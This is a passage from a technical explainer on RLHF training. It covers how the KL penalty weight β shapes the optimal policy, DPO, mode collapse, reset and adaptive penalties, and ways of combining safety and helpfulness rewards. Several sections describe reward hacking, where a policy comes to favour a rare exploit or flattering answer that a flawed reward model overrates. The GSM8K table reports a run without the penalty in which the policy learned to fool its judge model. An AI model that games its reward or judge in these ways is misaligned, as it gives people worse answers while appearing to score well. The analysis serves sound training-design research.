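Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. The reward model scores the good response correctly, slightly overrates a flattering one, and badly overrates a rare response that exploits a flaw in the scoring. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 4.48, 7.39 and 148.4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.400, 1.793, 1.470 and 0.148, which sum to 3.812. Dividing each product by that sum gives the β = 1 column.

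| Response | Proxy reward | Intended reward | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40.0% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Good | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 19.4% |
| Flattering | 2 | 0.5 | 19.9% | 30.1% | 38.6% | 26.3% |
| Exploit | 5 | −2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 53.3% |
| Mean proxy reward | | | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 3.48 |
| Mean intended reward | | | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
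| KL from reference | | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 3.24 |

As β falls, the mean proxy reward keeps rising, but the mean intended reward peaks at about 0.86 near β = 1.4 and then drops. Halving β from 2 to 1 lowers the mean intended reward by only 0.02, but halving it again to 0.5 lowers it by 1.46. A developer who found the first change harmless could easily fail to expect the much larger drop from the second.

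The drop is so steep because β appears inside an exponential. The log-odds of the exploit against the good response are $\ln(1/400) + 3.5/\beta$. They equal −2.5 at β = 1 and become positive once β falls below about 0.58.

A light penalty isn't harmful in itself. If the intended reward replaced the proxy, the target at β = 0.5 would give the good response 90% probability and have a mean intended reward of 1.37, higher than for any policy in the table. But no β corrects a proxy that scores flattery above the good response. Any finite β shifts the odds towards flattery, and a larger β only makes the shift smaller.

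The table describes the exact optimum. A real training run might miss the exploit for some time, because the reference policy produces it once in a thousand samples.

### Why β depends on the reward's scale

Suppose someone multiplies every score by a constant $c$. The objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect on the target as dividing β by $c$. In the example, doubling the scores at β = 1 gives the β = 0.5 column.

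InstructGPT's β of 0.02 therefore means little for a team with a different reward model. Training the reward model for longer can also increase the reward scale, because it keeps widening the score gaps on unanimous pairs. This weakens the penalty relative to the reward even if β stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's samples. Only the variance matters here, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy.

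In its standard form, GRPO also rescales the scores, dividing them by the group's standard deviation before subtracting the KL term. Relative to the raw scores, the penalty's weight is therefore β times that standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest on prompts where the scores barely differ.

### The Bayesian reading

The target formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the target distribution as the posterior. In the example at β = 0.5, the prior odds of the exploit against the good response are 1 to 400. The evidence multiplies these odds by $e^7$, or about 1,100, giving posterior odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the exploit. *Conditioning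 Predictive Models* (2023) also describes β in Bayesian terms, as setting how much the reward updates the prior, from a modest update when the penalty is strong to treating the reward almost as established fact when it is weak.

On this reading, the penalty is more than a safety measure added to reward maximisation. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward is perfectly accurate and the algorithm explores every response. Korbak and colleagues argue that we wouldn't want a language model to behave like this, since a single best response doesn't convey the model's uncertainty and leaves no variety.

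They also distinguish choosing the wrong target policy from failing to reach the right one. In the example, the target at β = 0.5 is wrong, so an algorithm that got closer to it would produce a worse policy.

The analogy doesn't help much with choosing β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data determine the strength of the evidence, but here the developer sets it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The analogy also doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments at Anthropic, average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

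### What a sign error showed about the two terms

In 2019, a bug at OpenAI showed what the reward and the KL penalty each contribute. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training then favoured the lowest-rated continuations while keeping the policy close to natural language.

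The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that lets workers halt a Toyota assembly line.

As a result, training maximised $-\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. In the four-response example at β = 1, this objective gives the poor response a probability of 77% and the exploit almost none. The poor response is still one that the reference policy often produces.

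Flipping the sign of the whole sum gives $-\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which corresponds to the incoherent outcome. The penalty becomes a bonus for leaving the reference policy. In the example, the best policy gives the exploit 100% probability because it is the rarest response, even though it now has the worst score. In a real language model, the rarest responses are random strings of tokens.

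Ziegler and colleagues also ran the sentiment task with the correct signs and no KL penalty. Different samples began with the same fragment, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also produced nonsense. An entropy bonus favours spreading probability over all strings, whereas the KL penalty favours staying close to the reference policy's distribution. The penalty was part of this task's specification, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

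### How DPO inverts the formula

The target formula gives the best policy for a known reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* runs it backwards, to find the reward for which a given policy is the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

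$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

We can check this against the β = 1 column. The log-ratio is $\ln(0.386/0.199) = 0.66$ for the flattering response and $\ln(0.470/0.400) = 0.16$ for the good one. The difference of 0.5 equals the gap between their proxy rewards. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts it to maximize the probability of the labellers' choices, which gives the DPO loss.

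The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward function in this way, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons. The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores rank wrongly. In the paper's experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

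DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, so a small β turns a modest majority preference into near-certainty, as in the earlier sycophancy example. Real DPO runs may not reach this optimum, especially with few comparisons per prompt.

### Why less variety can be the correct result

RLHF and related training often make a model's responses less varied. The obvious suspects are a poor algorithm or too little exploration. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that perfect optimisation can give the same result. Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses' probabilities under the target:

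$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When β is small, tiny differences in score become huge differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues cite 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.1, the target policy makes the higher-scoring one about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Few reward models are accurate enough to justify that much confidence in a difference of 0.1.

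When two answers have equal scores, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem do, the second term is zero and β drops out. If the reference policy uses one method fifteen times as often as another, the target policy does too, and lowering β will not make the rarer method more common relative to the other.

When one response has the higher score and another has the higher reference probability, the policy's preference switches between them at a single value of β. In one of the paper's simulations, the more familiar of two good answers scored 0.75 and the rarer one scored 1. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the preferred answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The exploit overtakes the good response in the four-response example for the same reason.

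Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety, though many expect it to. The target policy changes, but it can still concentrate on a single kind of answer.

The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse is consistent with all this. It shows that every response with a non-zero reference probability keeps a non-zero probability in the target, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will almost certainly never appear in a sample. Similarly, the claim by Korbak and colleagues that the penalty preserves the model's diversity holds only when score gaps are small compared with β.

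### Changing the reward to keep several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the target itself is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good score. Among the sampled responses above the threshold, it takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$. Each response $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

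$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

If we put this into the target formula, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ cancels, leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, up to normalisation. Every response above the threshold therefore has the same target probability, and responses below it keep their original rewards.

In the first test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to output either 1 or 2 at random, and every valid answer earned the same reward. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up with only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers at nearly equal rates and still learned the required format. The formula doesn't fully explain the collapse in the ordinary runs. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that settled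 on 2 moved away from its target. The optimiser probably caused some of the collapse too.

The second test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests with a public reward model. MARA modified the rewards used by RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO.

| Training | Training reward | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
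|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL direction | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL direction | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did well, but the standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward model's score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the usual-direction version's lead in distinct answers is within the noise. Under every method, including ordinary training and MARA, variety of wording rose but semantic diversity fell.

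The third test used language models that generate chemical structures. With MARA, they produced about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at the easier threshold in both tasks, and about 11–12% more at the harder one, where results varied more between runs. MARA didn't consistently improve broader measures of structural variety.

MARA relies heavily on the scores above its threshold. In the four-response example at β = 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives the good, flattering and exploiting responses a probability of 31% each. This raises the exploit's share from 3.9% and lowers the mean intended reward from 0.82 to zero. MARA therefore suits tasks where a high score reliably means a good answer, such as those where a program can check whether the output is valid. When the reward model is flawed, a strange response's low reference probability is useful protection, and MARA removes that protection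 for any response above the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as only a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Its alternative divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so rare successes count for more. The policy then moves towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This method, too, amplifies a rare response that the grader overrates.

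### Fixed, adaptive and reset penalties

The simplest choice is a constant β, which developers have mostly found by trial and error. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers rated InstructGPT poorly at β = 0 and β = 2, with the best results around 0.01–0.02. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports using 0.02 in most runs, a value chosen ad hoc to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable.

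That description suggests setting the KL divergence directly. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. Their controller updates β after each batch:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

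The KL penalty's weight, β, rises by up to 2% when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is above the target, and falls by up to 2% when it is below. The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

A KL target largely solves the scaling problem, because if the scores double, the controller raises β until the divergence returns to its target. But it controls only the average divergence, so the policy may barely change on most prompts and change drastically on a few. It can also hide a fault. If β keeps rising to hold the same divergence, the scores are pushing the policy harder against the penalty, and developers should find out why. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues also adjust the penalty automatically,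 because a strong fixed penalty limits improvement and a weak one risks instability.

Another option is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy and continue training. In theory, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The first round ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. With that policy as the reference, the second round ends at one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $i$ rounds the result is the target policy for a penalty of $\beta/i$. Two full rounds at β = 1 would give the four-response policy in the β = 0.5 column, where the exploit has a probability of 53%.

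In the summarisation experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, resetting the reference raised GRPO's win rate from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 70% for a model half that size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no gain. None of the fixed values of β that the researchers tried for the 1-billion-parameter model matched the resets. They attribute the gain to the path training took, which led to policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly, and where the reward model was more accurate. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the results.

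The pretraining term can preserve general skills, but it does little to stop a bad response from becoming common on the training prompts, even though it is sometimes described as another way of keeping the policy close to its starting point. If a model could set its response to each prompt independently, training on ordinary documents wouldn't affect the target for the prompts at all. The term affects those responses only because the model uses the same parameters for prompts and documents. InstructGPT's results fit this explanation, since the poor ratings at β = 0 came from runs that included the pretraining term.

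### Whether to drop the penalty

Several methods for training reasoning models in 2025 left out the KL term. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three variants of GRPO that did so. Their developers argued that the penalty may limit reasoning by holding the model too close to the reference policy. The recipes for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run a second, frozen model during training.

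The target formula shows when the argument about reasoning applies. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds of being right by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the target success rate is above 95%, but if it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the target rate is only about 2%. So a light penalty barely limits success on most problems but keeps it low on the hardest ones. Training rarely samples a correct answer to those anyway, at least at first. But training on easier problems can raise the policy's success on harder ones, and the penalty then limits that gain.

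*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides direct comparisons. The chat figures are win rates against reference responses, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The mathematics figures are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The last column shows the paper's alternative method, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient.

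| Task and grader | Parameters | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
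| Mathematics, judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the smaller model did 8 points worse with the KL penalty, and the larger one did about the same with or without it. With a learned judge, results were always worse without the penalty, though for the smaller model the difference was within the variation between runs. In the last row, leaving the penalty out was disastrous because the policy learned to fool the judge. All these models are small, so the size of the effects may not carry over to frontier models. But the pattern is what we'd expect if the penalty is needed mainly because the score is unreliable.

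Broader comparisons are weaker evidence about the KL term. In tests by Lu and colleagues, DAPO, which has no KL penalty, averaged 1.5 to 5 points more than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks across three small models. However, DAPO also changes the clipping and sample selection, so the gain could come from those. Both methods eventually overfitted and deteriorated. Lu and colleagues' own method has no KL penalty either, but it trained stably for much longer because it varied the wording and format of the instructions, so the KL penalty isn't the only way to stabilise training.

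Dropping the KL penalty doesn't prevent the loss of variety, and may make it worse. When correct answers earn equal rewards, any positive β, however small, gives a target policy that keeps them in the reference policy's proportions. If β is zero, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, so the objective no longer favours keeping several methods, and chance differences between samples can decide which one remains.

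Some training without a learned reward model still needs the penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) covers reasoning tasks with no answer key, where the reward is agreement with the majority answer among the model's own samples. The policy could earn a high reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. The method therefore excludes the final answer from both the reward update and the KL penalty, but keeps the penalty on the reasoning. If the policy degrades its reasoning to force agreement, it incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that the degradation changes a constant fraction of the tokens, so it doesn't rule out forcing agreement by changing only a few well-placed tokens.

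When the reward comes from a learned reward model or a judge, the sensible default is to keep the KL penalty and retune β whenever the reward's scale changes. When a reliable rule checks responses against a known answer, developers have good reason to try training without the penalty, provided they track the variety of responses as well as their accuracy and have another way to keep training stable.

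## Combining several reward signals into one score

The RLHF objective takes one total score per response, but developers usually want several qualities, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and the absence of dangerous content. Each quality can have its own reward model, classifier or rule. How developers combine the scores determines which failures a policy can offset by doing better on other qualities.

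Suppose we score two responses to a question about cleaning a bathroom on helpfulness and safety, where zero on either scale means as good as an acceptable reference response. Response X is thorough but leaves out a warning about mixing products, and scores 3 on helpfulness and −1 on safety. Response Y is shorter but includes the warning, and scores 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety.

### Weighted sums and their exchange rates

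The simplest method is the weighted sum from the composite objective, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$, with the reward model's score as one term.

With equal weights of 1, X gets 2.0 and Y gets 1.8, so training favours X. Compared with Y, X gains 1.8 points of helpfulness and loses 1.6 points of safety, so it scores higher as long as the safety weight is less than 1.125 times the helpfulness weight. The weights stay the same however unsafe a response is, so enough extra helpfulness can make up for any safety failure.

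Published weights can imply surprising trade-offs between rewards. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) extends DPO-style training to include extra rewards. Its test mixture gives simple language a weight of 0.95 and safety a weight of 0.05, with both scores running from 0 to 1. Making the text one school grade simpler raises the language score by 0.2, so moving the safety score across its entire range is worth about as much as simplifying the text by a quarter of a grade. The extra rewards therefore provide almost no protection against unsafe answers, although the method also trains on ordinary preference data, which may favour safe ones.

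*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two Bradley-Terry reward models. One response beats the reference response 90% of the time on both qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% of the time on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.39 in both cases, so summing the rewards gives the two responses the same score.

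### Switching between scores

Another option is to use only one score at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of Llama models, describes a switch between a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted the result to log-odds and standardised it, partly to balance it against the KL penalty.

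On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so it can't make up for a lower safety score, and a bare refusal may score as well as a useful safe answer. On other prompts, safety stops counting once its score passes the threshold. X's safety score of −1 corresponds to 0.27 on the 0–1 scale, which is above the threshold, so X wins on an ordinary prompt, while Y wins on a tagged one.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If the prompt was untagged, an unsafe response that the threshold missed would be scored for helpfulness alone.

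The formula can also raise a response's score when the response becomes less safe. An unhelpful response with $R_h = 0.05$ and $R_s = 0.5$ scores 0.05. If $R_s$ drops to 0.14, below the threshold, its score rises to 0.14. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, avoids this by giving every unsafe answer the same negative score and every safe answer its helpfulness score. If the penalty is below the lowest possible helpfulness score, no unsafe answer can outscore a safe one. But a fixed penalty gives the policy no reason to make an unsafe answer less harmful unless it becomes fully safe.

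### Squashing each score before adding

Wang and colleagues keep the sum but first pass each score through a function that flattens out at high values:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(s_k(x,y) - s_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $s_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Each $\sigma$ term is the predicted probability that the response beats the reference on one quality. Adding the logarithms multiplies these probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on every quality.

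For X, the probabilities are 95% for helpfulness and 27% for safety, which multiply to 26%. For Y, they are 77% and 65%, which multiply to 50%. The sums of log-sigmoids are −1.36 for X and −0.70 for Y, so training now favours Y.

Extra helpfulness adds little to the score once a response is well above the reference, so it can't make up for a serious safety failure. But the function is almost a straight line far below the reference, so if a response does badly on both qualities, the policy can still trade one for the other at a nearly equal rate.

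The reference scores are essential because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. If we add 3 to both safety scores in the example without changing the reference, the sums become −0.18 for X and −0.29 for Y, and X wins again. The same shift would not change the ranking under a plain sum. In tests on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues found that using the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score made results worse. Subtracting the reference without using the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the target formula predicts.

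They then trained a small PaLM 2 model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The squashed sum clearly beat the best of nine weighted sums. It was already ahead when the policy had moved only a little from the starting model, which suggests the benefit didn't come only from limiting reward hacking. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so the test couldn't detect biases in those data.

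Squashing doesn't remove the need for tuning. Raising the reference score for one quality makes training emphasize it for longer, so the reference scores set the balance between qualities, as the weights otherwise would. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses in this experiment, and acknowledge that their choices probably weren't optimal.

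### Constraints with a learned weight

Developers may find it easier to state how much harm they will accept than to choose a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model $R$ on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on harmlessness comparisons. The policy should then solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

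A positive cost indicates a harmful response, and a positive $d$ adds a safety margin. The limit is meaningful only if a cost of zero means the same thing on every prompt, which comparisons can't guarantee. So Dai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label each response safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to put the boundary between the two at zero.

A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training:

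$$\max_\theta\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda J_C$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy generates responses, and the two models score them.
2. PPO updates the policy to raise $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, minus a KL penalty. At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost have equal weight. At $\lambda = 4$, the cost has 80% of the weight.
3. A moving average of recent costs, plus $d$, gives an estimate of $J_C$. If it is positive, the policy is over the limit.
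4. The multiplier changes according to $\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k J_C$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. It rises if the policy is over the limit and falls if it is under.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 (the value in the last two of three training rounds) and $J_C$ stays at 2. The first update raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. Later increases are larger because $\lambda$ also appears on the right-hand side of the update rule, and $\lambda$ reaches about 4 after ten updates. If $J_C$ stayed at −2, ten updates would lower $\lambda$ only to 0.55. The multiplier therefore rises faster when there is too much harm than it falls when the penalty is unnecessarily strict.

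In the example, let the cost be the negative of the safety score. X has a cost of 1 and Y has a cost of −0.6, and X has the higher combined score as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.125. If these were the only possible responses and there were no KL penalty, the best policy with average cost limited to zero would give X 37.5% of the time, which makes the average cost exactly zero. No fixed weight would reliably produce this mix. Even at 1.125, where X and Y tie, every split between them is equally good.

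The main weakness of the method is that it constrains only the average cost, so the policy can offset harmful responses with very safe ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for each response, but switched to an average because the stricter version was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later alternatives. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

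Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, reduced the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%. Each round also added new preference data, and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the reduction can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4's judgments still favoured Safe RLHF. A finer search might have narrowed the gap. With a KL penalty, fixing the weight at the multiplier's final value gives the same optimal policy, so any remaining advantage would have to come from how training proceeded. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that handle images as well as text.

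Collecting separate judgments may be useful however developers combine the scores. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when giving a single overall preference.

### The point at which each reward stops helping

Safe RLHF limits harm but doesn't stop the policy from over-optimising the helpfulness score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to prevent this kind of over-optimisation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

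In one experiment, training on either of two rewards alone, without a KL penalty, made the evaluation score rise and then fall while the reward kept increasing. The reward value at which the evaluation score peaked is called the proxy point. A surface fitted to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. The rewards were correlated, so training on one also changed the other. A developer who finds a safe stopping value for each reward separately may therefore have the wrong values for the mixture.

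Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to reach its target:

$$\max_\pi\ -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[s_k] = \theta_k^* \ \text{ for every } k$$

where $\theta_k^*$ is the proxy point for reward $k$. Each reward has its own multiplier, which rises while the reward is below its target. Above the target, the multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. A fixed positive weight can't do this.

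This method beat ordinary PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It also remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did the proxy points found for each reward alone. The last result supports the idea that the proxy points move, although no run had reached the peak of the fitted surface.

The experiments used GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, and both the rewards and the evaluation were automatic. The method also needs at least occasional access to a trustworthy evaluation to find the proxy points. A version that searches for them during a single run saves computation but still needs that evaluation. The exact targets won't transfer to other models, but the reason they moved applies to any mixture of correlated rewards.

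### Rubrics and rules scored by a judge

For tasks without a single correct answer, a judge model can check each response against a list of criteria. If $G_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is the share of available points:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, G_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

When the score is a weighted sum, the policy can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others worth the same number of points. Suppose a medical rubric gives three points for advising urgent care and one point each for three aspects of presentation. A response that omits the advice but meets all three presentation criteria gets the same score as one that includes the advice but meets none of them.

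Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, distinguish such cases with a statistical model from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality $z$ passes criterion $j$ with probability $\Phi(a_j(z - b_j))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the judge's verdicts together, given a prior that favours average quality.

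Across four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward met on average 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than when it was trained with point totals. Each method had only one training run, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The reward is also based on the assumption that all criteria measure the same underlying quality. This is reasonable for a list of facts an answer should contain, but less so for a rubric where safer answers tend to be less helpful.

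The judge's verdicts can also be unreliable. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a Llama 3 judge that could give any score between 0 and 1 mostly gave 0, 0.5 or 1. Using its probability of answering "Yes" as the score gave finer distinctions, but this probability fluctuated when the rule had nothing to do with the prompt, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime. Adding "Irrelevant" as a third option solved this.

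### Research recipes from 2025 and 2026

Several research papers give enough detail to work out which trades their mixtures allow, although none of them is the recipe for a major commercial model. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, had a reasoning model extract rules from preference data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_\phi + 10\,r_{\text{rules}} - 7.5 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

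where $r_{\text{rules}}$ is the fraction of rules that a judge says the response follows. Subtracting 7.5 doesn't change the best policy, but multiplying by 10 gives the rules a lot of influence. A response that follows every rule gains 5 points over one that follows half of them. On a Bradley-Terry reward model's scale, a gap of 5 corresponds to a predicted preference of over 99%.

The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, after a correction for length. A model trained the same way without the rules won 15.1%, or 16.8% with settings chosen to control length. But the judge passed a response on a rule only if the response was also concise, so the rule term rewarded brevity too. The judge's verdicts were somewhat noisy. When it repeated the same check 100 times, about 83% of its answers agreed with the majority on average.

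*SafeSearch* uses a helpfulness reward on ordinary questions. On risky questions, it adds a format rule and a reward for each search query to the gate described above:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \lambda_s\Big(r^{\text{final}} + \lambda_q \sum_i r_i^{\text{query}}\Big)$$

A badly formatted answer loses any positive helpfulness score. Each safe search query earns a reward, and each unsafe one earns a penalty. Queries are scored separately because searching made answers more helpful but also riskier, and scoring only the final answer didn't reliably teach safe searching. Since every additional safe query earns more reward, the policy has an incentive to search more than it needs to unless something else limits the number of queries.

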